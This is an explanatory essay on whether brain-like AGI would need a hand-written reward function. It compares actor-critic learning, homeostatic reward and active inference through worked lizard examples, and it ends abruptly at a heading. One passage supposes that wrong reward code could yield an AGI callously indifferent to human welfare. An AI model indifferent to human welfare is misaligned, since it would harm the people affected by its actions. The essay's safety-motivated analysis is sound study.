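# Would a brain-like AI need a hand-written reward function? What three theories of the brain imply

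## The inference from the brain's reward system to a hand-written reward function

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (brain-like AGI) is a hypothetical AI that would learn and think by the same principles as the human brain and match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Some AI safety researchers study it before it exists. If they understood how a brain comes to want things, they might predict what such a machine would want and who would decide that.

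The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes develops one version of this reasoning in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised into 2026), a series of posts that describes the brain as a learning machine trained by innate rewards. He infers that the source code of a machine built on the same plan would include a rule for scoring events as good or bad, and that its programmers would supply that rule. But the inference may depend on which theory of the brain is right, because one rival theory replaces reward with a kind of expectation and another barely addresses motives.

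### Reward, value, world model and prior

The term "reward function" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over the long run. Rewards are numbers the program receives as it acts, and the reward function is the rule that produces them. Teaching slides from UT Austin give two simple examples. In a board game, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. In a grid that the program has to cross, the reward is −1 for every step, so shorter routes have a higher total reward.

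Byrnes supplies a small animal to think with in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). A cold-blooded lizard goes to warm spots when it feels cold and to cold spots when it feels hot. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a reinforcement learning algorithm in its brain produces this behaviour. With $T$ for the temperature outside the lizard's body, the reward function is

$$r = \begin{cases} +T & \text{when the lizard feels cold} \\ -T & \text{when the lizard feels hot.} \end{cases}$$

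At dawn a sunny rock earns the lizard more than its burrow does. By mid-afternoon, when the animal has overheated, the burrow earns more.

Now put a strip of cold shade between the burrow and the rock. Crossing it lowers the lizard's reward at once, and a lizard that looked only at the next moment would stay where it was. An experienced lizard crosses, because it has learned that the shade leads to the rock. Reinforcement learning captures this with a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward to be expected from a state:

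$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s \,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen next, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The shade has a low reward and a high value. If someone moved the rock, the lizard's values would have to change with experience, but the reward function would stay the same.

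The lizard may also learn that the sun reaches the rock in the morning, or that stone holds its heat after dark. This knowledge makes up a world model, the learned part of a system that predicts what will happen, including after its own actions. A world model can contain many facts about heat without specifying whether heat is desirable. Reinforcement learning that plans with such a model is called "model-based", and Byrnes thinks the brain uses a form of it that nobody has invented yet.

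A probability distribution divides a total probability of 1 among the possible outcomes. For example, someone who knows lizards might give 0.9 to a body temperature between 30 and 36 °C and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other temperatures. A prior is the distribution that a person or a system holds before new evidence comes in. Ordinarily a prior expresses belief, not desire. However, Byrnes also describes the lizard's behavior in terms of active inference, the theory that replaces reward with expectation, though he rejects this description as a confusing account of the same behavior that reinforcement learning describes plainly. In the active inference version, the lizard implicitly "predicts" that its body temperature will stay constant, and it walks to the rock to make the prediction come true.

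### The steps of the inference

The first premise is that most of the brain learns from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, Byrnes proposes that this is true of more than 90% of the human brain by volume. These parts begin by emitting signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. He compares them to a neural network whose adjustable numbers start at random. The cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath it, make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum adds about 10%. Byrnes calls all these parts the Learning Subsystem. On his account, the genome supplies the subsystem's learning rules, large-scale wiring plan and settings such as the speed of learning, but not the content it learns.

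The second premise is that the remaining tenth of the brain, the Steering Subsystem, works from birth. This subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, runs reflexes and sends the Learning Subsystem its training signals, including reward. The Learning Subsystem has no preferences of its own, so its reward has to come from somewhere else. In *Two subsystems*, the third post, Byrnes argues that if a squirrel's cortex and a human's run roughly the same algorithm, they learn different things mostly because their rewards differ. In his admittedly oversimplified picture, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in the fall. Similarly, one machine learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go depending on the reward and the data it receives. Byrnes claims that every human desire, including compassion and justice, comes directly or indirectly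 from the innate reward function.

Byrnes expects AI researchers to build a capable machine in the most direct way, by reverse-engineering the Learning Subsystem and adding only the drives it needs to learn at all. They could do this without copying the rest of the human Steering Subsystem, so they would have to choose any other drives themselves. The source code of a brain-like AGI would therefore contain what Byrnes calls a "reward function slot", where programmers could put anything they liked. The wrong code would produce an AGI callously indifferent to human welfare. Nobody knows what the right code would be, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) Byrnes called for a research field to find out.

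Neuroscientists disagree about the first premise. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorists Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George as likely allies. He lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, as opponents, because they think evolution gave the cortex specialised modules. The evidence from newborns is hard to interpret. Byrnes cites researchers who find that the cortex does not yet control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth, but he warns that researchers have disputed for decades even whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. If the modular view is right, some innate goals may lie inside the cortex, mixed with innate knowledge, and engineers who copied the learner would copy those goals too.

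Many AI researchers believe that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design. In an *Asterisk* essay otherwise sympathetic to Byrnes, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone writes that if these researchers are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

### What "hand-coded" means for a genome and for a programmer

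Marblestone describes the steering rules as "hand-coded" by evolution. The quotation marks are his, and the term is figurative because evolution doesn't plan. The phrase rests on an analogy in Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), which compares the human genome to the code repository for training a program to play Pac-Man, a human lifetime to the training, and an adult's thought and action to the trained player. The analogy leaves out evolution because the engineers who wrote the code take its role.

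When applied to a genome, "hand-coded" means that a rule is in place before experience begins rather than learned from it. Byrnes borrows the programmers' term "business logic" for code that directly carries out a particular practical requirement, as when tax software attaches an extra form to every filing from California. He gives similar examples for the genome, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or producing a feeling of hunger when undernourished and starting to reward the cortex for getting food.

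Such rules have to be compact. Alexei Koulakov of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology research institute, estimates that the wiring of the cortex can hold about 280 terabytes of information, equivalent to 32 years of high-definition video, while the genome can hold only about one hour's worth. The genome therefore cannot list every connection in the cortex, but the cortex could still start out with useful abilities. Koulakov and his colleagues built an algorithm that compresses a neural network through a similar bottleneck, and the resulting network could play Space Invaders competently without training. Compact code can carry skills as well as rewards, so the first premise needs other support.

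The genome also cannot refer to anything that the animal will learn. A mouse's visual cortex may come to represent hawks, but no one can predict which neurons will do this, so the genome cannot attach a reaction to them. According to Byrnes, this is why the brainstem has its own visual system, the superior colliculus. A mouse can react to a dark shape expanding overhead without a concept of a hawk. Similarly, a genome can specify the lizard's reward function because the function depends only on temperature and a feeling of cold or heat, both of which a few sensors can supply.

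A programmer can choose a purpose, write a rule for it, and later reread and change that rule. Byrnes imagines a machine learning researcher forced to build an AI that increases a bank balance. He bets that the researcher's source code will contain a reward function that refers to the bank balance. No animal's brainstem contains anything like that. But the programmer shares the genome's second handicap. Code can use a bank balance directly because the bank's computer reports it as a number, whereas "cure Alzheimer's disease" refers to a concept in the AI's learned world model, and nobody writing the reward function knows where in the model that concept will be or what form it will take.

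The word thus covers two different cases. In both, the rule precedes the learning and comes from outside the learner, but only in the programmer's case does anyone intend or understand it. Biology can support the claim that a brain-like learner needs such a rule. No finding about the hypothalamus could establish that a person will write it, because that depends on how engineers work.

### Presence, separability and authorship

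Not all of the theories use the concept of reward, so a wider term helps in comparing them. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* uses "goal specification", here meaning whatever in a system determines which outcomes count as good, in any notation. The agenda treats reward functions as one reasonable way to write down a goal, which researchers should re-examine from time to time. Byrnes also allows for a goal specified without a reward function. In a discussion of *Reward function design: a starter pack*, he remarks that programmers who had managed to express the right motivation completely in code could delete the reinforcement learning and put the motivation straight into the planner.

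Restated in these terms, the claim that programmers will fill a reward slot contains three claims, and each can fail without the others.

One question is whether the system contains a goal specification that it did not learn in its lifetime. This excludes goals like getting out of debt, which a person forms from innate drives and learned ideas together. The weather-forecasting supercomputer that Byrnes contrasts with a thermostat has no such specification. It has an elaborate model of the weather, and its designers can score its forecasts for accuracy, but nothing in the machine ranks sunshine above rain.

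Separability means that someone could replace the goal specification and leave the world model as it is. This looks easy for the lizard on the reinforcement learning account. If someone swapped the plus and minus signs in the reward function, the lizard would come to seek cold when it is cold, using the same knowledge of where the sun falls. It would have to relearn its value function, which estimates totals of the old reward. By contrast, Byrnes describes a mouse's escape from birds as a brainstem circuit that detects the bird, wired directly to another that makes the mouse run. The mouse has an innate aim in the sense that the circuit exists because it keeps mice alive, but no component specifies that aim separately from the reaction. Anyone who wanted the mouse to approach birds would have to rewire the reflex.

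The remaining question, authorship, is whether engineers write the goal specification. A company might train one neural network on people's ratings of good and bad behaviour and use its output as the reward for a second network. The first network exists before the second begins to learn, and the company could replace it without changing what the second has learned about the world. But no engineer wrote the rule that the first network applies. It learned that rule from people's ratings, through a training procedure that engineers wrote.

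The bank-balance program meets all three conditions, which makes it a misleading example to generalise from. A plan to make AI safe by choosing a good reward function needs all three to hold. Without separability, engineers might have to disturb the machine's knowledge to correct its goal. Without authorship, they could read all the source code and still not learn what the goal was.

Three theories of the brain give different accounts of where a goal comes from. In actor-critic theories, which roughly include Byrnes's own account, a critic learns to predict reward, and its prediction errors train an actor to make better choices. Active inference, which grew out of neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the mismatch between a model's predictions and sensory input. It represents what an animal seeks as a prior preference, a probability distribution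 that assigns high probability to the outcomes the animal seeks. Jeff Hawkins's cortical-column theory describes the neocortex, the large outer sheet of the mammalian brain, as many small repeating units that each learn models of the world. A lizard has no neocortex, so this theory fits the example only by analogy, as an account of how an animal might learn where the warm rock is.

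## Actor-critic theories: reward from fixed circuits trains the rest of the brain

In actor-critic learning, a single number, the prediction error, trains both the critic and the actor. *Tamping Ramping*, a paper on dopamine signals, describes the critic and actor as separate memory structures. Many neuroscientists think the brain computes something like this number and distributes it using dopamine, a chemical that neurons release to influence other neurons.

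### The prediction error and the two updates

Suppose that an animal moves from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ and receives a reward $r$ on the way. The prediction error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The first two terms are the reward just received and the discounted value of the new state, and their sum is what the move turned out to be worth. The last term is the critic's earlier estimate, so a positive $\delta$ means that things went better than expected. Researchers call this method temporal-difference (TD) learning because it compares estimates from successive moments.

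The critic corrects its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error, the learning rate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

The actor applies the same error to $p(s,a)$, its tendency to take action $a$ in state $s$:

$$p(s,a) \leftarrow p(s,a) + \alpha\delta$$

An action becomes more likely if its result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* gives both rules in a simpler form for tasks that end after one choice, where the error is $r - V$. In that version too, the critic updates $V$ no matter which action the animal chose, so $V$ measures how well the animal does in a state given its current habits, not how good any one action is.

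The lizard's trip from its burrow through the shade to the warm rock illustrates the rules. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and let every value start at zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the chill of the shade and give the lizard its only reward, $r = 1$, as it leaves the rock after basking. The trip ends there, so the next state has a value of zero.

On the first trip, the lizard learns nothing until it leaves the rock. At that point $\delta = 1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 1$, and V(rock) becomes 0.1. On the second trip, the step from shade to rock still brings no reward, but V(rock) is now 0.1. The error is $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.1 - 0 = 0.09$, so V(shade) becomes 0.009, and the actor's tendency to take that step rises by the same amount. The burrow gets a value only on the third trip.

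| After trip | V(burrow) | V(shade) | V(rock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.00081 | 0.0252 | 0.271 |
| Very many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

If crossing the shade costs 0.2, its value settles at −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7. The experienced lizard crosses anyway.

Everything in the table follows from the rules except the 1 that the lizard received at the rock. The algorithm computes $V(s)$ and $V(s')$, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are settings that affect how it learns, but $r$ comes from outside the algorithm. If $r were zero everywhere, every entry in the table would stay at zero and the actor would never learn to prefer one action to another. If $r$ were −1 at the rock, the same arithmetic would teach the lizard to stay away. Byrnes similarly points out that MuZero, a program that learns to play board games and video games, would produce random outputs forever if its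 reward function always returned 0.

### The striatum and dopamine

Researchers usually map the theory onto the brain by starting with dopamine neurons in the midbrain, whose brief bursts and pauses in firing resemble $\delta$. These neurons mainly target the striatum. According to *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, researchers have proposed that the upper (dorsal) striatum is the actor and the lower (ventral) striatum is the critic, based on evidence that the dorsal part supports the selection of actions and the ventral part links stimuli to outcomes.

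Another proposal, from Houk and colleagues, divides the striatum by tissue type. *Morphological elucidation of basal ganglia circuits contributing reward prediction* describes their model, in which a tissue called the matrix selects actions and scattered patches called striosomes hold the critic's values. Neurons in the striosomes directly inhibit dopamine neurons, and this inhibition could supply the minus sign in front of $V(s)$. Some other input would have to signal the reward to the dopamine neurons to complete the sum.

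The actor's update also has a plausible mechanism. *Basal ganglia*, a chapter of the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, describes two opposing sets of neurons in the striatum. "Go" neurons release a movement from inhibition, and "No" neurons hold it back. A burst of dopamine strengthens the active connections onto Go neurons and weakens those onto No neurons, and a dip does the opposite. An action that ends better than expected is therefore easier to release next time.

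The mapping of actor-critic learning onto the brain is widely taught, but which algorithm the brain uses remains an open question. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* reports evidence from brain scans that people learn the values of actions as well as states, whereas a plain actor-critic learner does not learn action values. Such results are evidence about how the brain uses reward, but they leave open how it decides what counts as reward.

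### How a fixed circuit comes to reward a learned concept

A lizard with three states needs only a short list of values, but people can think of far more things than any list could hold. Many of these, such as mortgages, did not exist while human brains were evolving. Byrnes proposes a model-based version of actor-critic learning in which the critic evaluates thoughts. He presents this as his own hypothesis, not the consensus in neuroscience.

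In this version, the cortex acts as a Thought Generator, which combines the actor with the world model. It settles on one thought at a time, such as a memory, a plan or an interpretation of what the eyes see. Its knowledge and current sensory input limit which thoughts are possible. For example, a person sitting at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar but cannot think that they are doing it now.

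Other circuits, the Thought Assessors, receive the Thought Generator's activity and learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Byrnes places them mainly in the striatum and parts of the amygdala, and suggests there may be hundreds or thousands. One might predict goosebumps, and another might predict that the body will release the stress hormone cortisol. The assessor that corresponds to the critic predicts valence, Byrnes's term for the brain's overall estimate of whether a thought is good or bad.

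The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with information from its own sensory circuits about pain, hunger, taste and so on. It then sends back the actual valence. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can start to control the muscles. If it is low, the thought disappears and the Thought Generator produces another.

*The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (revised 2024), the fifth post in Byrnes's series, uses digestive enzymes to explain how the assessors learn. A predictor in the Learning Subsystem outputs an amount of enzyme to produce. Most of the time a fixed circuit uses that amount and returns it to the predictor as the correct answer, so there is no error. The circuit overrides the predictor when food arrives and there is too little enzyme, or when production has continued for a long time without food. Each override changes the predictor's connections, until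 overrides in the two directions are about equally common. By then production starts before the meal, in response to any useful clue, including a plan to eat.

The fixed circuit can be simple because it only has to respond after an outcome has happened. For example, it needs to sense food in the mouth but not to recognise a restaurant.

Valence works in the same way. Byrnes imagines being cold downstairs and thinking of putting on a cosy sweater that is upstairs. When he put it on in the past, brainstem circuits for warmth and touch responded, and the Steering Subsystem overrode the predicted valence with a high one. The error strengthened connections to the valence assessor from cortical neurons active at the time, including those that represent the idea of the sweater, so the idea alone now produces a high prediction. While he is on the stairs, the Steering Subsystem has no evidence of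 warmth yet, so it uses the prediction as the actual valence and he keeps climbing. A circuit that responds to warmth now rewards the thought of a sweater, although no gene refers to sweaters.

Such a brain could also learn faster than the lizard in the table, whose values spread back from the rock by one state per trip. The person's surroundings change on the way upstairs, but the idea of the sweater stays in mind, so the brain can learn to connect the pleasure to the idea in a single step.

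Byrnes defines value differently from the textbooks, which changes what "reward" means. In standard reinforcement learning, a value estimates the total of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks values in the brain are closer to a prediction of the next override, whenever it comes. He gives the example of a stubbed toe, which does not seem twice as bad when it hurts for 40 seconds instead of 20, although a simple total would imply that it is. The two definitions agree when the only reward comes at the end, as it did for the Go program AlphaGo, which received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. On Byrnes's definition, a reward corrects the current estimate of how things are going and already takes future prospects into account.

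Marblestone's Asterisk essay describes how the same mechanism might extend an innate reaction to new situations. Byrnes thinks that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter in response to slight signs of danger, such as tickling, when there is no reason to suspect serious trouble. A Thought Assessor could first learn to predict this reaction during tickling and peekaboo. As the child acquires concepts of embarrassment and social threat, the assessor could learn to respond to those too, and the child would laugh at jokes.

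Marblestone considers the theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes says his proposed wiring fits what he has read, but admits the evidence is not very solid either way. So far, the model mainly shows that simple innate circuits could, in principle, produce desires for things the circuits cannot represent.

### Why a learner that starts blank needs something else to set its goals

The case for a separate source of goals begins with the claim that most of the brain learns from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes bases that claim partly on anatomy. The cortex handles vision, language and movement with broadly similar tissue, and even its three-layered and six-layered areas change gradually from one to the other. A single learning algorithm could do all these jobs if different areas received different inputs, much as engineers can train one type of neural network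 to generate text, images or robot movements. Byrnes sees no way for areas running the same algorithm to do such different jobs without learning.

He also points to granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in a very large number of ways. An adult's cerebellum contains about 50 billion of them. Byrnes thinks their fine wiring is random, because the genome has too little room to specify so many connections and because genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If he is right, later stages must learn which combinations matter before they can use the mixed signals. This evidence is strongest for regions full of granule cells. Elsewhere, a believer in innate modules could reply that similar-looking tissue may have different inborn connection strengths.

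Inborn behaviour does not by itself refute the claim. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one but contains no instructions for singing. Its learning circuits learn to sing by trial and error. Every bird of the species might end up with the same song, and an observer would rightly call it innate, even though the part of the brain that produces it started blank.

If the learner does start blank, the genome cannot attach a goal to a concept that has yet to be learned, as in the earlier example of the mouse and the hawk. This applies even to the concept of having many descendants, which would be the obvious thing to reward because evolution favours animals that have them. No fixed set of neurons stores that concept, and some people never acquire it.

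A blank learner also contains nothing that makes friends good and lions bad rather than the reverse. It would learn to seek out lions if being attacked produced enough reward. Better predictions would not determine which it prefers, because an accurate model of lions helps an animal find them as much as avoid them. Byrnes asks why someone on a hunger strike cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If the answer is that freedom leads to something else, we can ask why the person cares about that. He concludes that the chain of reasons must end in something that just feels good or bad, and that an innate drive must cause that feeling.

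None of these steps involves a prediction error or a total of rewards, so the argument applies to any learner that starts blank and ends up with goals, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Byrnes draws for machines. Something other than the learned content must favour some outcomes over others, but it might not be a reward function. In Byrnes's own model, for example, the goosebumps assessor receives a correct answer to imitate, not a score to increase. An innate circuit could also specify a range of body temperatures and leave the animal to find actions that return its temperature to that range.

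The preference could also come from the examples a system learns from. A program that learns to imitate people can act as if it shared their aims, though nobody has written a reward for those aims. Byrnes thinks that large language models get most of their abilities from this kind of imitation, which he regards as profoundly different from anything in biology. If he is right, imitation could give some machines a preference without a reward written for it, but this would not apply to machines that learn as brains do.

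This whole argument depends on the brain's learning regions starting out blank, which defenders of innate modules reject. Byrnes himself would not be surprised to find minor exceptions, such as a small group of cells in a mostly blank region that produces some useful behaviour without learning it. Such exceptions would undermine his argument only if they were widespread in the cortex.

### Reward as a return to bodily set points

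The argument for an outside source of goals does not say what that source rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, whoever designs the model decides this in advance. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived the reward from the needs of the body instead. Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each variable $h_i$ has a set point $h_i^*$, its ideal level, and the animal's "drive" measures how far its internal state $H$ is from all the set points together:

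$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ determine how steeply the drive rises. With both equal to 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose the lizard's only set point is a body temperature of 33 °C, and let $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, so that the drive is the square of the deviation. Warming from 25 to 28 °C reduces the drive from 64 to 25, a reward of 39. Warming from 30 to 33 °C gives a reward of only 9, and warming from 36 to 39 °C gives −27. Warming by three degrees on the same rock is therefore very rewarding to a cold lizard, slightly rewarding to a cool one and punishing to a hot one. This one formula replaces the two separate rules for when the lizard feels cold and when it feels hot.

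The formula also explains some familiar features of motivation. A rise of six degrees from 25 °C earns a reward of 60, less than twice the reward for a rise of three, so the lizard should prefer a certain three degrees to an even chance of six or none, a form of risk aversion. With several variables and $n > m > 1$, a large deficit in one need makes relieving another less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that calcium deficiency reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

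Their central result is that seeking this reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective, provided that the animal discounts the future. In discrete steps, the algebra is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,[D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})] = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The animal cannot change its starting drive, $D(H_0)$, so when $\gamma$ is less than 1, it gets the most reward by minimizing the final sum, its discounted future deviations. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. A lizard that nearly froze and then recovered would get as much reward as one that stayed comfortable all day. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals discount future rewards.

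Because the learner seeks future as well as immediate reward, it can act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the temperature drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned the same response.

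A blank learner can learn to avoid danger without experiencing it if each small step toward the danger is punished. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit at a time. It never strayed more than 40 units away in a million steps, because each step in the wrong direction brought an immediate punishment. Small, reversible steps make this task easy. Walking toward a cliff brings no punishment before the fall, which may be why animals also have fixed reactions that need no learning.

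The theory must explain why dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once, although digestion is slow. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a food or drink will reduce the drive, and bases the reward on this estimate. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach, even though both routes satisfied their thirst. The proposal also explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes nutritious but contains no calories. The link between taste and nutrition may be innate or learned. If it is learned, reward depends partly on knowledge acquired during life.

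Researchers have begun to use the same reward in artificial agents. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it would let a robot learn to meet several needs without a reward system outside its body. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds that the set points are not arbitrary, because an agent depends on them to keep functioning. This is true of battery charge, which a robot needs to keep running. But the designer still has to decide which variables the robot should regulate, at what levels and how strongly. The hardware limits these choices and the rule is shorter, but it is hand-written.

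Byrnes doubts that anyone should give powerful machines such drives. In a discussion of *Value loading in the human brain*, he says he would not want a robot to have an innate desire to recharge its battery. He would prefer it to want only what its supervisor wants, or to act ethically, and to recharge as a means to that end.

### Goal specifications in actor-critic theories

All these theories include a goal specification that the animal does not learn. In the basic algorithm, it is the rule that produces $r$. Byrnes puts it in the fixed circuits of the Steering Subsystem, and Keramati and Gutkin put it in the drive function and its set points. Evolutionary psychologists who reject the idea that the cortex starts out blank would keep these innate goals and add others.

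The specification can also be separated from the world model, as in the earlier example of swapping the signs in the lizard's reward function, though the learned values would have to change. In a human brain, values and knowledge are more closely connected. On Byrnes's account, the neurons that represent kittens shivering in the rain both help a person reason about kittens and supply the input that an assessor uses to predict crying. But he places the learned meaning of "getting out of debt" in connections within the cortex, and the learned desire to do it in connections in the striatum. New goals would require changes to the connections in the striatum but could leave those within the cortex alone.

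Actor-critic theories give the least support to the claim that engineers would write the specification. For animals, Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the constants $m$ and $n$ as quantities that evolution adjusts. For machines, Byrnes expects developers to include the drives a learner needs and choose the rest themselves. In *Two subsystems*, he suggests that the necessary drives include curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an innate tendency to attend to human faces and speech. Developers would add human social instincts only if someone worked out how those instincts operate and persuaded developers to include them. This forecast may be right, but it does not follow from the algorithm, because the equation for $\delta$ works equally well whether $r$ comes from a rule a programmer wrote or from a network trained on people's ratings.

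## Active inference: preferences as prior expectations

Active inference extends predictive processing, a theory of perception, to action and motivation. A reinforcement learning theorist can accept predictive processing and still reject active inference.

*The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) traces predictive processing to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as unconscious inference. The brain receives only nerve signals and has to work out which objects would produce them. The paper illustrates this with a painting by Giuseppe Arcimboldo that looks like a bowl of vegetables one way up and a face the other. The paint is the same both ways, so the viewer must supply the face.

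In the 1990s, the mathematician David Mumford proposed a way for the cortex to do this. A higher area, which deals with more abstract features, sends a lower area a reconstruction of what the lower area should be receiving. The lower area sends back only what the reconstruction missed, called prediction errors, and the higher area revises its interpretation to reduce them. Over longer periods, the same errors can train the connections between neurons. Each error has a weight, called its precision, which reflects how reliable the signal is. In fog, for example, errors from the eyes should count for less.

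None of this involves motivation. A model-based reinforcement learner also needs a world model and could learn one from errors of this kind. These errors concern sensations, whereas the error $\delta$ in actor-critic learning concerns reward.

Active inference adds that an animal can reduce a prediction error by acting. To raise an arm, on this theory, the brain predicts the signals that the arm's muscles would send if the arm were already up. The prediction is wrong at first, and reflexes correct the error by moving the arm. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Sun and Firestone quote in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), treats motives the same way, so that a desire to drink a glass of water is a prediction that one is drinking it. Most of the dispute about active inference concerns this step from movement to desire.

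### Surprise and free energy

The theory begins with a technical meaning of "surprise", which does not require the agent to feel surprised. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) define the surprise of an observation $o$ as $-\ln P(o)$, where $P(o)$ is the probability that the agent's model assigns to $o$. If a lizard's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a body temperature between 30 and 36 °C, a temperature in that range has a surprise of about 0.1, and one outside it has a surprise of about 2.3.

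Calculating $P(o)$ exactly would mean adding up every hidden state of the world that might have caused the observation, and there are usually far too many. The agent instead minimizes a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise and is easier to calculate, the variational free energy:

$$F = D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\big] - \ln P(o)$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state, $Q(s)$ is what the agent currently believes about it, and $P(s\mid o)$ is what the agent would believe if it reasoned perfectly from the observation. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q(s)$ is from $P(s\mid o)$, and is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Free energy is therefore surprise plus a penalty for imperfect reasoning. The formula can be rearranged so that the agent can compute free energy using only its own model and current beliefs, without knowing $P(s\mid o)$.

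Imagine the lizard wakes in the dark and feels warmth under its belly. Before that, it thought it was equally likely to be on the rock or in the burrow. Its model gives warmth a probability of 0.9 on the rock and 0.1 in the burrow, so the overall probability of warmth was 0.5 and the surprise is 0.69. If the lizard still thinks the two places are equally likely, its free energy is 1.20. If it becomes 90% confident that it is on the rock, its free energy falls to 0.69. Better beliefs cannot reduce free energy further, because 0.69 is the surprise itself, so the lizard has to move to get less surprising sensations.

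### Choosing a plan

An animal cannot calculate the free energy of observations it has not made yet. It has to score its plans by what it expects to observe. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, describe the calculation. For each plan $\pi$, the agent uses its world model to predict the states it will pass through and the outcomes it will observe. It compares these predicted outcomes with its prior preference, written $C$. Then it adds a term for uncertainty. The total is the expected free energy:

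$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o\mid C)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]$$

The first term, risk, is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The second term, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Here $H$ is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. The agent is most likely to choose plans with a low $G$.

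Suppose it is dawn and the lizard's $C$ gives 0.9 to a comfortable temperature and 0.1 to an uncomfortable one. The lizard can stay in the burrow, where it has a 20% chance of being comfortable. It can go to its usual rock, where passing clouds leave it cold on 20% of mornings. Or it can try a new rock, which it is 80% sure faces the morning sun. If the new rock does face the sun, the lizard is certain to be warm there. Otherwise, it is certain to be cold.

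| Plan | Chance of comfort | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the burrow | 0.2 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 1.86 |
| Go to the usual rock | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Try the new rock | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The two rocks offer the same chance of comfort, so a lizard that cared only about this morning's temperature would have no reason to choose between them. The new rock scores better because a visit would reveal which way it faces, while the lizard has nothing left to learn at the usual rock.

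Friston and colleagues simulated a rat whose food was in either the left or the right arm of a T-shaped maze. A cue in the lower arm showed which one. The rat had two moves and could not leave the left or right arm after entering it. They gave finding food a utility of 3, finding none a utility of −3, and every other outcome, including the cue, a utility of 0. Utilities here are logarithms of probabilities, so the rat "expected" food about 20 times as strongly as a neutral outcome ($e^3 \approx 20$). For about the first 20 of 32 trials, the rat visited the cue before going to the food. The food had been in the same arm since the first few trials, and once the rat was confident it would be there again, it skipped the cue and went straight to that arm.

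### The case for replacing reward

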